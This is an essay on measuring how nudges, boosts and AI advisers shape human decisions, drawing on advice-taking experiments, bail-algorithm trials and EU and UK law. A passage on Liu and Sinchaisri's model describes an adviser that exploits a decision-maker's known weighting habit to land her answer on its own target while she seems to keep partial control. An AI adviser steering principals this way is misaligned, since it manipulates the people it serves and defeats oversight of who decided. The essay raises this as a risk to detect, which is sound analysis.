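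Neil Levy goes further and argues that nudges typically give people reasons. A default, for example, works partly as a recommendation. An officer who finds "approve" already ticked can infer that someone at the agency thinks most flagged claims are sound, and she may be sensible to give that some weight. Levy is probably right about some defaults. A supervisor could check by telling the officers that the software now ticks a box at random. If they stop following the tick, they had been treating it as evidence, but if they keep following it, inertia is the better explanation. Even officers who treat the tick as evidence learn from it only what someone else thinks about flagged claims in general, and nothing about the claimant's back.

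It is also uncertain how much nudges affect behavior. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, cites a 2022 analysis that found no remaining evidence for their effect after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. An agency should therefore measure how a default affects its officers before relying on it or worrying about it.

In their 2019 paper "Nudge versus Boost: A Distinction without a Normative Difference", Andrew Sims and Thomas Müller argued against drawing a moral line between the two. Cases that support them are easy to think of. The agency could run an open, voluntary course that builds a lasting skill at spotting dishonest claimants but never mentions honest claimants who fill in forms badly. That course would be a boost, and it could harm claimants more than a default that the officers themselves had voted for.

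In *Moving from nudging to boosting*, Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) criticised nudging on moral grounds for treating people as bundles of weaknesses. They think this "deficit model" did harm in the pandemic, when British officials delayed stay-at-home rules partly because they expected the public to tire of them. Most people kept to the rules despite the hardship. Bovens (2025) replied in *The ethics of boost* with a case in which better understanding might lead to more deaths.

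His example is a graphic by Mike Pearson about breast cancer screening. It uses whole numbers, as advocates of boosting recommend, to show what happens to 200 women with and without screening.

| Out of 200 women | With screening | Without screening |
|---|---|---|
| Die of breast cancer | 3 | 4 |
| Go through treatment and survive | 12 | 8 |
| Have a cancer that would never have harmed them, and never learn of it | 0 | 3 |

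For every 200 women, screening saves one life and leads to three needless treatments, which comes to about 1,300 lives and 4,000 needless treatments a year. Of the twelve survivors in the screened group, eleven would have survived anyway. The British National Health Service (NHS) declined to publish the graphic. Its leaflet gives the per-200 figures in words but leaves out the comparison among survivors. Bovens suspects that the NHS feared the graphic would put women off screening. He suggests that a health service might reasonably "boost a bit less to save a few more lives".

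In *A reply to Luc Bovens* (2025), Hertwig, Michie and colleagues objected that the graphic leaves out false positives and the distress and costs they bring. They think women need fuller information and should make the trade-off themselves, rather than have it made for them by a medical industry with its own interests or by officials who ignore differences in what women want.

The point about false positives is correct, but it doesn't remove the conflict Bovens describes. If anything, learning about false alarms gives a woman another reason not to attend. The stronger part of the reply is about who should decide. Some women would accept a lot of needless treatment for a one-in-200 chance of being saved, and others would not. People who leave information out of a leaflet so that more women attend make that trade-off for them. This might still be good public health policy, but it doesn't improve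 the women's judgment. It isn't epistemic paternalism either, since its purpose would be to save lives, not to make anyone's beliefs more accurate.

Bovens's second argument concerns consent. Advocates of boosting approve of self-nudging, in which people arrange their own surroundings to steer themselves. For example, Hertwig and colleagues recommend a phone app that makes users wait before it opens social media, which cut their use by 57 percent after six weeks. Bovens asks why a person who may steer herself this way may not also authorize her husband to plan healthier meals, or an elected government to set defaults. His argument strongly supports the legitimacy of nudges, but consenting to a nudge doesn't make the resulting choice the person's own assessment, just as Hanna's considered decision to follow her adviser doesn't mean that she judged the warehouse worker's claim.

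Bovens also noticed that an intervention can boost one person and nudge another. Hertwig and colleagues count longer family meals as a boost because children then eat more fruit and vegetables. But Bovens points out that the parent gains the skill, while the children just eat what is in front of them. Similarly, a dashboard that helps a supervisor at the agency design better defaults may build her competence but not her officers'.

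### Advisers that ask questions

Koralus argues that AI makes the problems of nudging much worse because an AI adviser can fit its nudges to each user and apply them to nearly every daily decision. People can discuss and object to a warning that everyone sees on a soda bottle, but they have no shared experience to complain about if each person gets a different private nudge. They may also learn less, because a system that filters their options according to its own model of the world gives them fewer chances to find out that the model is wrong.

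Refusing AI help altogether would leave people overwhelmed, so Koralus proposes advisers that question people as Socrates did. The aim is what he calls erotetic equilibrium (from the Greek word for questioning), in which a person would keep her judgment whichever of the appropriate questions she took up. An officer's refusal of a claim reaches this state if she would stand by it after asking when the doctor examined the claimant, whether anyone saw him on a bad day, and what the GP's letter says, though she need not actually ask them all. Koralus thinks a change of mind on the way to this state is the person's own, even if someone else supplied the question.

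He adds that a question can also manipulate. In one of his examples, someone in a hurry orders dinner through a delivery app. Left alone, he would choose fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and he would stand by that choice on reflection. Then a banner asks whether he has seen what is most popular today, and he orders that instead for fear of missing out. The banner removed no options and contained nothing false, but it led him to a choice he would not stand by on reflection.

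This makes the choice of questions very important, and Koralus concedes that nobody can fully settle which ones are appropriate. His model is a good philosophy tutor, whose views determine which questions come up but who lets students answer them differently. A biased tutor could still do a lot of harm. An adviser that asked "Could he be exaggerating?" about every claim would have pushed Ines in the same direction as one that called every claim a fraud risk, and the push would have been harder to spot. An inspector should therefore check whether the adviser questions weak grounds for refusal as often as weak grounds for approval.

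Koralus's case is philosophical, and he reports no trial of such a system. A chess experiment provides some evidence on a simpler version of the idea. For *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Poulidis, Ge and colleagues recruited about 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of them with official master titles. They played full games under three conditions. In some games, an AI tool showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it told them only that the position was critical and left them to find the move. In the rest, they had no help.

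Naming a move and only calling for attention both led to better results than no help. Naming the move improved the immediate decision most, as expected from a tool that plays far better than any human. But players who were given the move made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the next moves, when they had no help. Players who got only the call for attention improved less at the critical moment but played better on the moves that followed. Poulidis and colleagues conclude that naming a move substitutes for human judgment, while a call for attention complements it.

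They explain the later mistakes by a loss of effort and rhythm. Some players would agree, including one who admits in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* that he got lazy and trusted the signals. Another possible explanation is that the recommended moves were too hard to follow up. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that the best move is only best if the player can find the right moves after it. A strong engine may lead an amateur into a position that the engine would win but the amateur can't understand, so the amateur could think hard all along and still go wrong. If laziness is to blame, the adviser should say less, but if the positions are too hard, it could recommend a slightly weaker move that the player knows how to follow up.

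The benefit of a bare call for attention also depends on skill. Such a call gave expert players more than 70 percent of the benefit of seeing the move, while weaker players got less out of it and often needed more explicit help. For Tom, "check when the doctor examined him" might be enough, but a trainee may not see why the date matters. And when there is no time to think, as when two aircraft are about to collide, Poulidis and colleagues accept that the system should tell the pilot what to do.

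By Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's standards, the call for attention is a short-term boost at most. It prompts a player to use the skill she has, but it also reveals that this is a moment worth stopping for, which nobody tells her in an ordinary game. Better play over the next few moves doesn't show that she has learned to recognise such moments herself. A related training study gives some reason for hope. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that chess students improved by 64 percent with automatic help alone and by 30 percent when they could also ask for more.

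Principals can also learn to manage their advisers. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) proposes simple rules for people who talk to chatbots over long periods and may gradually change their views without noticing. Before starting, the user decides whether the system is a tool or an adviser. During the conversation, she asks for the strongest counterargument and treats repeated rewording of the same question as a sign to stop. Before acting, she checks independently, and more thoroughly if more is at stake. These rules would be boosts in the full sense if people kept them up, because they work with any adviser. So far they are a proposal within a research agenda.

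### A checklist for a piece of counsel

An inspector can put these questions to a report, a screen or a conversation before testing anyone who uses it.

- Does the counsel name an option, or does it point to something in the case? If it does both, delete the recommendation and see whether what is left would help anyone to decide.
- Who chose the evidence, and for what purpose? Look for omissions that nobody announced, and check whether the principal can reach the full record in the time she has.
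- Would the influence still work if she knew exactly how it worked? If not, it is steering her.
- Can she go against it without much more effort than it takes to agree?
- Does it have any effect if she does nothing? A default does, while an explanation or an exercise needs her to take part.
- Does it press equally hard in both directions? Read a batch of cases together, because a slant like the one that changed Ines rarely shows in a single report.
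- What should she be able to do next month without it, and is that a skill or only a habit? If the answer is "nothing", the counsel may still help her judge today's case, but it is at best a short-term boost.
- Whose competence does it build? It should be that of the person who has to decide.

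## Measuring how far advice moves a choice

Inspecting a piece of advice shows how it is likely to affect people, but measuring how far it moved a particular person requires recording her opinion before and after she sees it. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1990s, and most researchers who study reliance on AI advisers now use the same design. The resulting numbers are easy to collect and compare. They measure influence but don't show who decided, because advice can influence a person heavily while she still judges the case for herself.

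### The judge-advisor experiment

In this design the "judge" is the person who decides, and the "advisor" is the person or system whose advice she sees. The experiment has three steps.

1. The judge reads a question, such as what a flat rents for, and records an initial estimate.
2. The experimenter shows her the advisor's estimate, often as a bare number without reasons.
3. The judge gives a final estimate. She can keep her old one, copy the advisor's or settle somewhere in between, and some experimenters pay her more for being accurate.

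The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advisor's estimate that she moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a benefits officer estimates how many weeks a claimant will be unable to work. She says 100, the adviser says 160, and she settles on 130. She has moved 30 of the 60 weeks between her first estimate and the adviser's, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The weight can also fall outside that range. It would be about −0.17 if she had moved away from the advice to 90, and 1.2 if she had overshot it to 172.

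A decision to approve or refuse a claim has no halfway point, so researchers count decisions instead. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and give the formulas for two common measures, each of which appears in eight of the experiments:

agreement fraction = final decisions that match the recommendation / all decisions

switch fraction = initial disagreements in which the person changes to the recommendation / all initial disagreements

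The switch fraction is the weight of advice for yes-or-no decisions. If we score a refusal as 0 and an approval as 1, every initial disagreement has a weight of either 0 or 1, and the switch fraction is the average of these weights. The agreement fraction is a looser measure because it also counts cases where the person agreed with the adviser from the start. When people see the advice together with the question, we can calculate only the agreement fraction. Twenty of the 22 experiments at least partly avoided this problem by asking for a decision before showing the advice.

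### How far people usually move

If the judge and adviser are equally good and make their mistakes independently, the judge should on average move halfway toward the adviser's estimate, because averaging cancels some of the errors. Most people move less, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. One explanation is that the judge knows her own reasons but not the adviser's.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta‑analysis of the weight of advice in decision‑making*, pooled 346 results from 129 sets of data, covering 17,296 people. When the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, for example by calling the adviser a novice, people moved 32 percent of the way from their initial estimate to the advice. They moved 37 percent when the description was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested good advice, for example from an expert. The description was the only characteristic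 that independently predicted how far people moved. Their age, their gender and how individualist their country was did not.

People discount an adviser surprisingly little when they have reason to think the adviser is bad. They still move about a third of the way toward the advice, only five percentage points less than for an adviser they know nothing about. The description of an adviser also need not match the quality of the advice. If a supplier calls a tool an "expert system", officers may move further toward its advice before it has given any correct advice.

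Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) studied AI advice in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*. They had 69 participants on a university course play a city manager who makes forecasts, such as how many applications a grant programme will receive. They wrote all the advice beforehand and labelled some of it as coming from the city's own AI system, some from a personal AI assistant and some from a human expert. On average, participants gave the advice about as much weight as in the older research, and gave slightly more to the human expert's. The differences between labels were small enough to be chance, and each label came with different tasks in a fixed order, so the experiment cannot show what effect the labels had.

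Liu and Sinchaisri also calculated the weights in a second way, from the same rounds.

| Label on the advice | Average of the participants' own weights | Single weight fitted to all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| City's AI system | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI assistant | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The city's AI system goes from last place to first because the fitted weight counts each round in proportion to the square of the gap between the advice and the participant's initial forecast. If a participant moves 1 unit towards advice that is 10 units away, and 70 units towards advice that is 100 units away, her two weights are 0.1 and 0.7, which average 0.4. The fitted calculation counts the second round a hundred times as much as the first and gives 0.69. Neither figure is wrong, so readers who see that people give AI advice a weight of 0.65 need to know how the researchers calculated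 it.

When participants saw advice from both AI sources, the fitted weights were 0.37 for the city's system, 0.28 for the personal assistant and 0.35 for the participant's own forecast. Neither adviser dominated, but together they accounted for almost two-thirds of the answer. An officer who checks the agency's system against a chatbot may therefore overestimate how independent their own judgment is.

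All these weights were measured with the advice already on the screen. In another part of the experiment, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal assistant's forecast. Twenty of the 69 never saw it in ten rounds, and three saw it every time. So if an adviser is optional, an agency also needs to know how often each officer consults it.

### Two officers with the same figures

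When the adviser disagrees with Officer A, she still goes back to the medical evidence. Officer B usually just changes his answer, but if he has already drafted the letter to the claimant, he keeps his original decision to avoid writing another letter.

Each officer decides 200 claims and at first disagrees with the adviser on 60 of them. The adviser is right in 40 of those disagreements and wrong in 20. Neither officer changes a decision that the adviser agrees with.

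| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the adviser is right (40 claims) | 34 | 30 |
| Switches when the adviser is wrong (20 claims) | 11 | 15 |
| All switches (60 claims) | 45 | 45 |
| Switch fraction | 75% | 75% |
| Final decisions that match the advice (200 claims) | 185 | 185 |
| Agreement fraction | 92.5% | 92.5% |

A supervisor who had only the two fractions would conclude that the officers use the adviser in the same way. The officers differ in which recommendations they accept, but the agency can see this only if it knows the right answers, which requires a separate test. Raees and Papangelis also criticize both measures for not accounting for whether the advice was correct.

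The agreement fraction is the weaker of the two. If nobody abandons a decision that the adviser shares, it equals

*a* + (1 − *a*)·*s*

where *a* is the share of cases in which the person agrees with the adviser from the start and *s* is the switch fraction. For both officers, that is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925. Now take a third officer who reaches the adviser's conclusion by herself on 95 percent of claims and never switches on the rest. Her agreement fraction is 95 percent, higher than Officer B's, although the adviser has not changed a single one of her decisions. Unfortunately, agreement is often all that an agency can calculate, because its software logs the recommendation and the final decision but not what the officer thought beforehand.

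### What the numbers leave out

A group's average weight may not match the weight any one person gave the advice. If ten officers have an average of 0.5, each may have moved halfway to the adviser's estimate, or five may have ignored it and five copied it. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, cite four earlier experiments in which judges either kept their own estimate or adopted the adviser's in close to half of all cases, and took the plain average of the two in only about a fifth.

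Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 experiments with a model that treats declining, adopting and compromising as separate choices. Compromise was the most common overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but the pattern varied a lot between studies and individuals, and in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised. An agency should therefore report how often each officer declines, adopts and compromises. An office average of 0.4 could hide an officer like Hanna, who follows the recommendation without opening the file, but her individual figures would make her easy to spot.

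The ratio also breaks down when the advice is close to the initial estimate. If the officer and the adviser both say 100 weeks, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the adviser says 102 and the officer changes her answer to 110, perhaps because she has remembered something about the claimant's job, the weight is 5. In their main summary of these weights, Liu and Sinchaisri dropped rounds with a gap of less than five units and cut off values below 0 and above 1. This is reasonable, but it excludes cases in which advice can still matter. An officer who was unsure of her estimate may stop checking once the adviser confirms it. In the officers' figures, the switch fraction similarly leaves out the 140 of 200 claims on which officer and adviser agreed. Officer A might examine all 60 disagreements carefully and accept the other 140 without further checks.

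A moderate weight doesn't prove that the principal kept partial control either. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, the adviser wants the final answer to land on a target and knows how the principal usually responds. In the simplest case, with a single adviser, the best recommendation is

initial + (target − initial) / weight

Suppose the adviser knows that the officer who starts at 100 weeks always moves halfway toward the advice, and wants her to end up at 130. It should recommend 160, as in the example above. She appears to have kept half of her own view, but she ends up exactly where the adviser wanted. The adviser would need to know her initial estimate and her habits, which an AI system could learn if it saw her answers before and after advice on every claim. Precise steering may be harder in practice. When Liu and Sinchaisri had one AI source offset the other's errors, participants' average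 error was 24.9 instead of 30.3, a difference that chance could explain.

Asking people for an initial judgment changes the behaviour being measured. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes earlier research in which Buçinca and colleagues tried three ways of making people rely less on bad AI advice, one of which was to make them decide before they saw it. The three methods reduced this reliance more than simple explanations of the advice did. An agency that asks for initial judgments only during a two-week audit may therefore find that its officers are independent, then lose that independence when it removes the question from the form. The figures describe normal practice only if the agency keeps the question permanently. Even then, a change between the two answers need not come from the advice, since people can also change their minds on a second look.

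The most serious problem is that a heavy weight may be exactly what good judgment requires. Bednarik and Schultze work out the best weight for a judge and an adviser whose errors are independent and centred on the truth:

best weight on the advice = *J* / (*J* + *A*)

Here *J* is the variance of the judge's errors (their average squared size) and *A* is the variance of the adviser's. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5. If *J* is 3 and *A* is 1, the best weight is 0.75. The final estimate then has an error variance of 0.75, compared with 1 for either copying the adviser or taking a plain average. If the adviser's error variance were 1/99 of the judge's, the best weight would be 0.99. By this formula, the people in Bailey and colleagues' studies who moved 48 percent of the way towards an expert probably moved too little.

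The formula assumes that judges know how their own ability compares with the adviser's, and people often don't. In an experiment by He and colleagues, 249 people worked on logic problems, and those who overestimated their own performance relied less on an AI system than they should have. A supervisor who rewarded officers for giving advice a low weight might therefore promote the ones who most overestimate themselves.

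Bednarik and Schultze's result is about accuracy, though, and an officer could follow it without thinking about the case in front of her. She could look up both error rates, set the weight at 0.75 and apply it to every claim. Her own initial estimate would still affect the final one, but in yes-or-no decisions her initial judgment may have no effect on the result. The agency's adviser is right in 40 of the 60 disagreements, so an officer who knew only this would do best to switch to the adviser's answer every time, for a switch fraction of 100 percent. That might be a sensible policy, but the adviser would have decided every disputed claim.

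All three measures also need a clear moment at which the advice arrives. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes set-ups by what the human can do. A driver using a route planner might only be able to take or refuse the one route on offer, or might choose from several at the end. In a third set-up, the driver says "I want to visit my sibling" and the planner asks about timing, luggage and passengers before it suggests a route, or perhaps a train. The judge-advisor design suits a single recommendation followed by a single answer. It hardly fits the third set-up, because the driver has no route in mind at the start and each reply shapes the next question. The same problem arises when a minister spends an hour talking through a policy with a chatbot.

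In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers have mostly studied reliance on technology in fields with clear standards for a right answer. They argue that overreliance on AI is harder to detect in life choices, creative work and ethical judgments, where it may matter more. If someone gives an adviser's forecasts of grant applications a weight of 0.4, we can infer little about how far they would follow the same adviser on whether to leave a marriage.

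### Reliance as a legal test

Courts sometimes have to determine whose decision it was without any record of what people thought beforehand. In at least two areas of law, they look at how closely one party follows another.

In data protection law, the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment (*Case C‑634/21*, 2023) began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. It outlined its methods but kept the factors and their weightings secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it affects someone legally or in a similarly significant way. The judges held that a score meets all three conditions if it plays "a determining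 role" in whether a bank grants credit.

The judges refused to treat the score as preparation for the bank's decision, because that would leave a gap in borrowers' protection. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score because it had not made a decision, and the bank would be unable to explain it without having seen how it was calculated.

The German court found that banks nearly always refuse after an insufficient score. This is close to an agreement fraction for negative recommendations alone, which is a useful refinement. Suppose the agency's adviser recommends 100 refusals and 100 approvals, and an officer follows 99 of the first and 86 of the second. Her overall agreement fraction is 92.5 percent, the same as for Officers A and B, but she approves only one of the 100 claimants the adviser recommended refusing. A switch fraction would be better evidence that the score determined the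 outcome, because it would leave out applicants the bank would have refused anyway. But the bank would have to record a view of each applicant before seeing the score.

The judgment gives no percentage at which a bank draws "strongly" on a score, and Mondaq treats what the phrase means in practice as an open question. According to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, the ruling settled that the article prohibits solely automated decisions in principle, with exceptions, so the degree of reliance can determine whether a scoring business needs a special legal basis. That degree depends mainly on how lenders behave, as MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out, so SCHUFA could fall under the rule because of bank practices it doesn't control.

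The dispute has since moved to what people can find out about automated decisions. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that, after a further EU judgment in February 2025, a court in Wiesbaden held that those who make automated decisions must explain their procedures and principles precisely and accessibly. Under Britain's test of meaningful human involvement, a high agreement fraction is at most a reason to examine what the person did.

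The other area is company law. Someone who runs a company from behind the scenes could otherwise avoid a director's duties by never joining the board, so British law has the concept of a shadow director, which Witney traces back to an Act of 1917. Section 251 of the Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as a person whose directions or instructions the directors are "accustomed to act" on. The test concerns a pattern of behaviour, so it would not be enough for the board to follow instructions once. In the leading case, *Deverell* (2001), the Court of Appeal accepted that advice can count as a direction, and that someone can be a shadow director even if the board keeps some discretion.

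The section then makes exceptions. A person does not become a shadow director merely because the directors act on advice he or she gives in a professional capacity, on instructions or advice he or she gives under a power conferred by statute, or on guidance he or she gives as a government minister. A board that has followed its solicitor's advice every time for ten years has an agreement fraction of 100 percent, but that alone does not make the solicitor a shadow director. Parliament seems to have recognised that giving advice a heavy weight doesn't prove the adviser is running the company, since sensible directors usually do what a competent lawyer recommends.

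The words "by reason only" keep the exception narrow. If the solicitor also picked the company's suppliers and told the board whom to hire, a court could look at the whole relationship. It is less clear how the section would apply to AI advice. An AI system cannot be a director of any kind because it is not a legal person, but the firm that supplies it is a legal person. If a board routinely did whatever the system recommended, a court might have to decide whether the supplier was giving directions, and whether a software subscription counts as advice given in a professional capacity.

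## Asking what the principal would have chosen otherwise

A board that has followed its solicitor's advice for ten years may be taking orders or getting good advice, and the record of agreement looks the same either way. To tell which, we need to know what the board would have done in situations that never arose. The question "would they have chosen otherwise?" can refer to three such situations. The warehouse worker's disability claim, which the adviser recommended refusing, can illustrate them.

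- Without any advice: would the officer have refused the claim if she had read the file with no adviser?
- With the opposite recommendation: would she have refused if the adviser had recommended approval and the file had stayed the same?
- With different facts: would she have refused if the file had contained a scan of a fractured spine and the adviser had still recommended refusal?

People who ask what someone would have chosen otherwise usually mean without the advice, but the answer is a poor guide to who decided. Suppose Hanna, who refused the claim without opening the file, is strict when she does read files and would have refused this one anyway. The advice then made no difference to the outcome, yet she did not judge the claim. Officer A meant to approve it until the adviser pointed her to a physiotherapist's note on page 40. She found the note, thought about it and refused, so the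 advice changed her decision, but she still judged the claim herself.

So depending on advice is not a fault in itself, since good evidence should change people's minds. The sign that advice has replaced a person's judgment is that their choice changes with the recommendation but not with the facts. Hanna's choices show this pattern. Officer A, by contrast, would go back to approving the claim if the note turned out to be about another patient, whatever the adviser recommended. Testing an officer with both the opposite recommendation and changed facts shows how much they respond to the reasons in the file and how much to the recommendation itself.

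### Running the test on old files

An agency can create both situations with archived claims, where no claimant is waiting for an answer.

1. Choose old files on which senior officers agree about the right decision, and which the officer has not seen before.
2. In the first set, reverse the adviser's recommendation and leave the file alone.
3. In the second set, change one decisive fact and leave the recommendation alone. A fact is decisive if it settles the claim under the agency's rules. For example, the tester might add a certificate of terminal illness that qualifies the claimant automatically, or remove one.
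4. In the third set, change nothing. This shows how often the officer departs from the agreed answer for other reasons, such as tiredness.
5. Mix the files into the officer's ordinary work, a few each week, and make sure the software sends no letters.

If the adviser normally gives reasons, a reversed recommendation needs new ones, and they should come from the real contents of the file because false reasons could mislead even a careful officer. Showing a recommendation without reasons is simpler.

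In an invented example, Officer B receives 40 files of each kind. He follows the reversed recommendation in 32 of 40 files but responds to the changed fact in only 6 of 40. He reaches the agreed answer on 38 of the 40 untouched files, so carelessness explains little. Because the samples are small, the true rates could plausibly be 65 to 90 percent for the reversed recommendations and 7 to 29 percent for the changed facts. Even at the values most favourable to him, 65 and 29 percent, he follows the recommendation much more often than he responds to the facts.

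Other combinations would mean something else.

| Follows the reversed recommendation | Responds to the changed fact | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of 40 | 6 of 40 | The recommendation settles his decisions |
| 32 of 40 | 34 of 40 | He trusts the adviser on doubtful claims but reads the files |
| 5 of 40 | 34 of 40 | He judges for himself and gives the advice little weight |
| 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 | He relies on some part of the file that the tester left alone |

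The result describes how Officer B usually decides. For any single claim, such as the warehouse worker's, it gives only the odds that he judged it himself.

Too many strange recommendations in one week will make an officer suspicious. He may then read more carefully than usual, and the test will underestimate how much he normally defers. It also helps to include some files in which only an irrelevant fact changes, because people can respond to the wrong things. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI advice in criminal courts, describes a study of 62 American judges by Angelova and colleagues. Judges departed from the algorithm's recommendations because of facts about the defendant, but only some of them picked facts that mattered. Those whose decisions beat the recommendations were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating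 circumstances. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

### What an officer can learn from an opposite recommendation

Officer B might defend his 32 files by arguing that the adviser is usually right, so its recommendation is evidence, and that it is sensible to change his mind when the evidence changes.

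This is a good argument for some of the files. Suppose the adviser is right on nine claims out of ten, and its mistakes are independent of the officer's. An officer reads a file and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that approval is the right answer. Then the adviser recommends refusal. Her odds that approval is right become

odds after = odds before × (1 − *q*) / *q*

where *q* is the adviser's accuracy. They fall from 7:3 to 7:27, which is a chance of about 21 percent, so she should refuse. With an adviser this reliable, she should stick to her own view only if she is more than 90 percent sure of it.

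The tester therefore needs to know how clear each file was. Suppose senior officers had graded 20 of the reversed files as close and 20 as clear, where "clear" means that a competent reader would be nearly certain of the right decision. If Officer B followed the reversed recommendation in 19 of the close files and 13 of the clear ones, the 19 prove very little, but the 13 are much harder to defend because anyone who had read those files properly would have had good reason to reject the recommendation.

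The adviser's reliability is even less of an excuse for Officer B's record on the changed facts. If a certificate makes an officer 99 percent sure that approval is right, the odds still favour approval by 11 to 1 after the adviser recommends refusal. Officer B could reply that the adviser read the certificate too, so the recommendation already takes it into account. That is a fair reply when the medical evidence is complicated, because the adviser may have weighed something better than he could, but not when a fact settles the claim by rule. If everyone with the certificate qualifies, a recommendation to refuse must be a mistake, however reliable the adviser is.

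### A trial with real defendants

A court can withhold release recommendations in some cases, as one in Dane County, Wisconsin, did in a randomised trial, but it can't reverse them when people are waiting to hear whether they will go home.

After an arrest there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Another formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), staff calculated the PSA in every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. A court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival,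 so prosecutors could not choose a defendant's group.

Nobody can observe the same judge deciding the same case both with and without the PSA. But the last digit of the case number determined whether the judge saw the PSA, and that digit has nothing to do with the defendant. The two groups of cases were therefore alike on average, so any difference in decisions beyond chance must come from showing the PSA. Comparing the groups gives the average effect of the advice, but it doesn't show which defendants would have received a different decision.

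The first analysis covered 1,891 people at their first arrest in the study. The judge gave 705 signature bonds among the 943 cases without the PSA and 705 among the 948 cases with it, so the advice had no apparent effect on the number of signature bonds. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) also compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including those the judge never saw.

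| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

When shown the PSA, the judge became harsher where it recommended bail and more lenient where it recommended release, and the two shifts cancelled out in the total. Agreement with the recommendations rose by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Without the PSA, the judge disagreed with about 30 percent of the recommendations, so showing it removed nearly a fifth of the disagreement. That fifth is the trial's closest equivalent to a switch fraction, but it is a net figure and would hide any cases in which the judge moved away from the recommendation.

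It is harder to find out whether the decisions got better, because nobody learns how a person who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But random assignment means that the share of defendants who would have behaved well on a signature bond is about the same in both groups. If the judge gives signature bonds to two more of these people per hundred cases when the PSA is available, two fewer must have received needless bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore estimate the change in errors without knowing how many errors there were, and they found no significant change. They also found that if the court had simply followed the PSA's recommendations, it would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge did.

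An average can still hide good effects on some people and bad effects on others. To look for these, Imai and colleagues used principal stratification, which groups people by how they would behave under each possible decision. "Safe" defendants would cause no trouble whether the judge released or detained them. "Preventable" ones would offend only if released, and "risky" ones would offend either way. Nobody can tell which group a defendant belongs to, but with some assumptions researchers can estimate the size of each group and the effect of the advice within it. For missed court dates, Imai and colleagues estimated that about 67 percent of defendants were safe. Useful advice should make a judge more lenient towards the safe group and stricter towards the preventable one.

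They found little overall effect in any group for missed court dates or new crimes. They also found hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women regardless of their risk, and stricter towards men who were more likely to commit violence. If the result for women is real, the advice changed decisions without helping the judge tell one woman's case from another's.

These estimates need stronger assumptions than comparing the two groups does. One is that a harsher decision never makes anyone more likely to offend, which could be false if having to find bail money leaves someone desperate. Another is that the data include everything that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. But defence lawyers sometimes told the judge about a defendant's job or family, and the researchers had no record of this. Allowing for some hidden influence of this kind changed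 their results little, but it made the estimates for women very uncertain.

A newer trial in Utah has better records and is closer to the work of a benefits agency, because judges there decided from paper files with no hearing. For *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) obtained everything the judges saw in 9,855 cases. Judges imposed cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7 percent of all cases when they did not see the PSA and 46.1 percent when they did. Among cases where the PSA recommended release, judges granted it about 20 percent of the time without seeing the recommendation and 28 percent of the time after seeing it. The advice had some influence, but judges still rejected most of its recommendations to release.

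Influence may also grow with exposure. Jiang, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility*, followed 4,445 people in Dane County through up to three arrests. Showing the PSA raised agreement at the first and second arrests. At the third, the effect was statistically significant only where the judge had also received the PSA at both earlier arrests. Only 315 people had a third case, so this is weak evidence. If influence does grow with exposure, it also complicates the comparison, because a judge who sees the PSA in half of all cases may learn how it ranks defendants and apply that ranking in the other half. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) examines a related problem by rerunning the Dane County data with simulated judges, to see how the estimated effect changes when judges respond differently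 to the scores.

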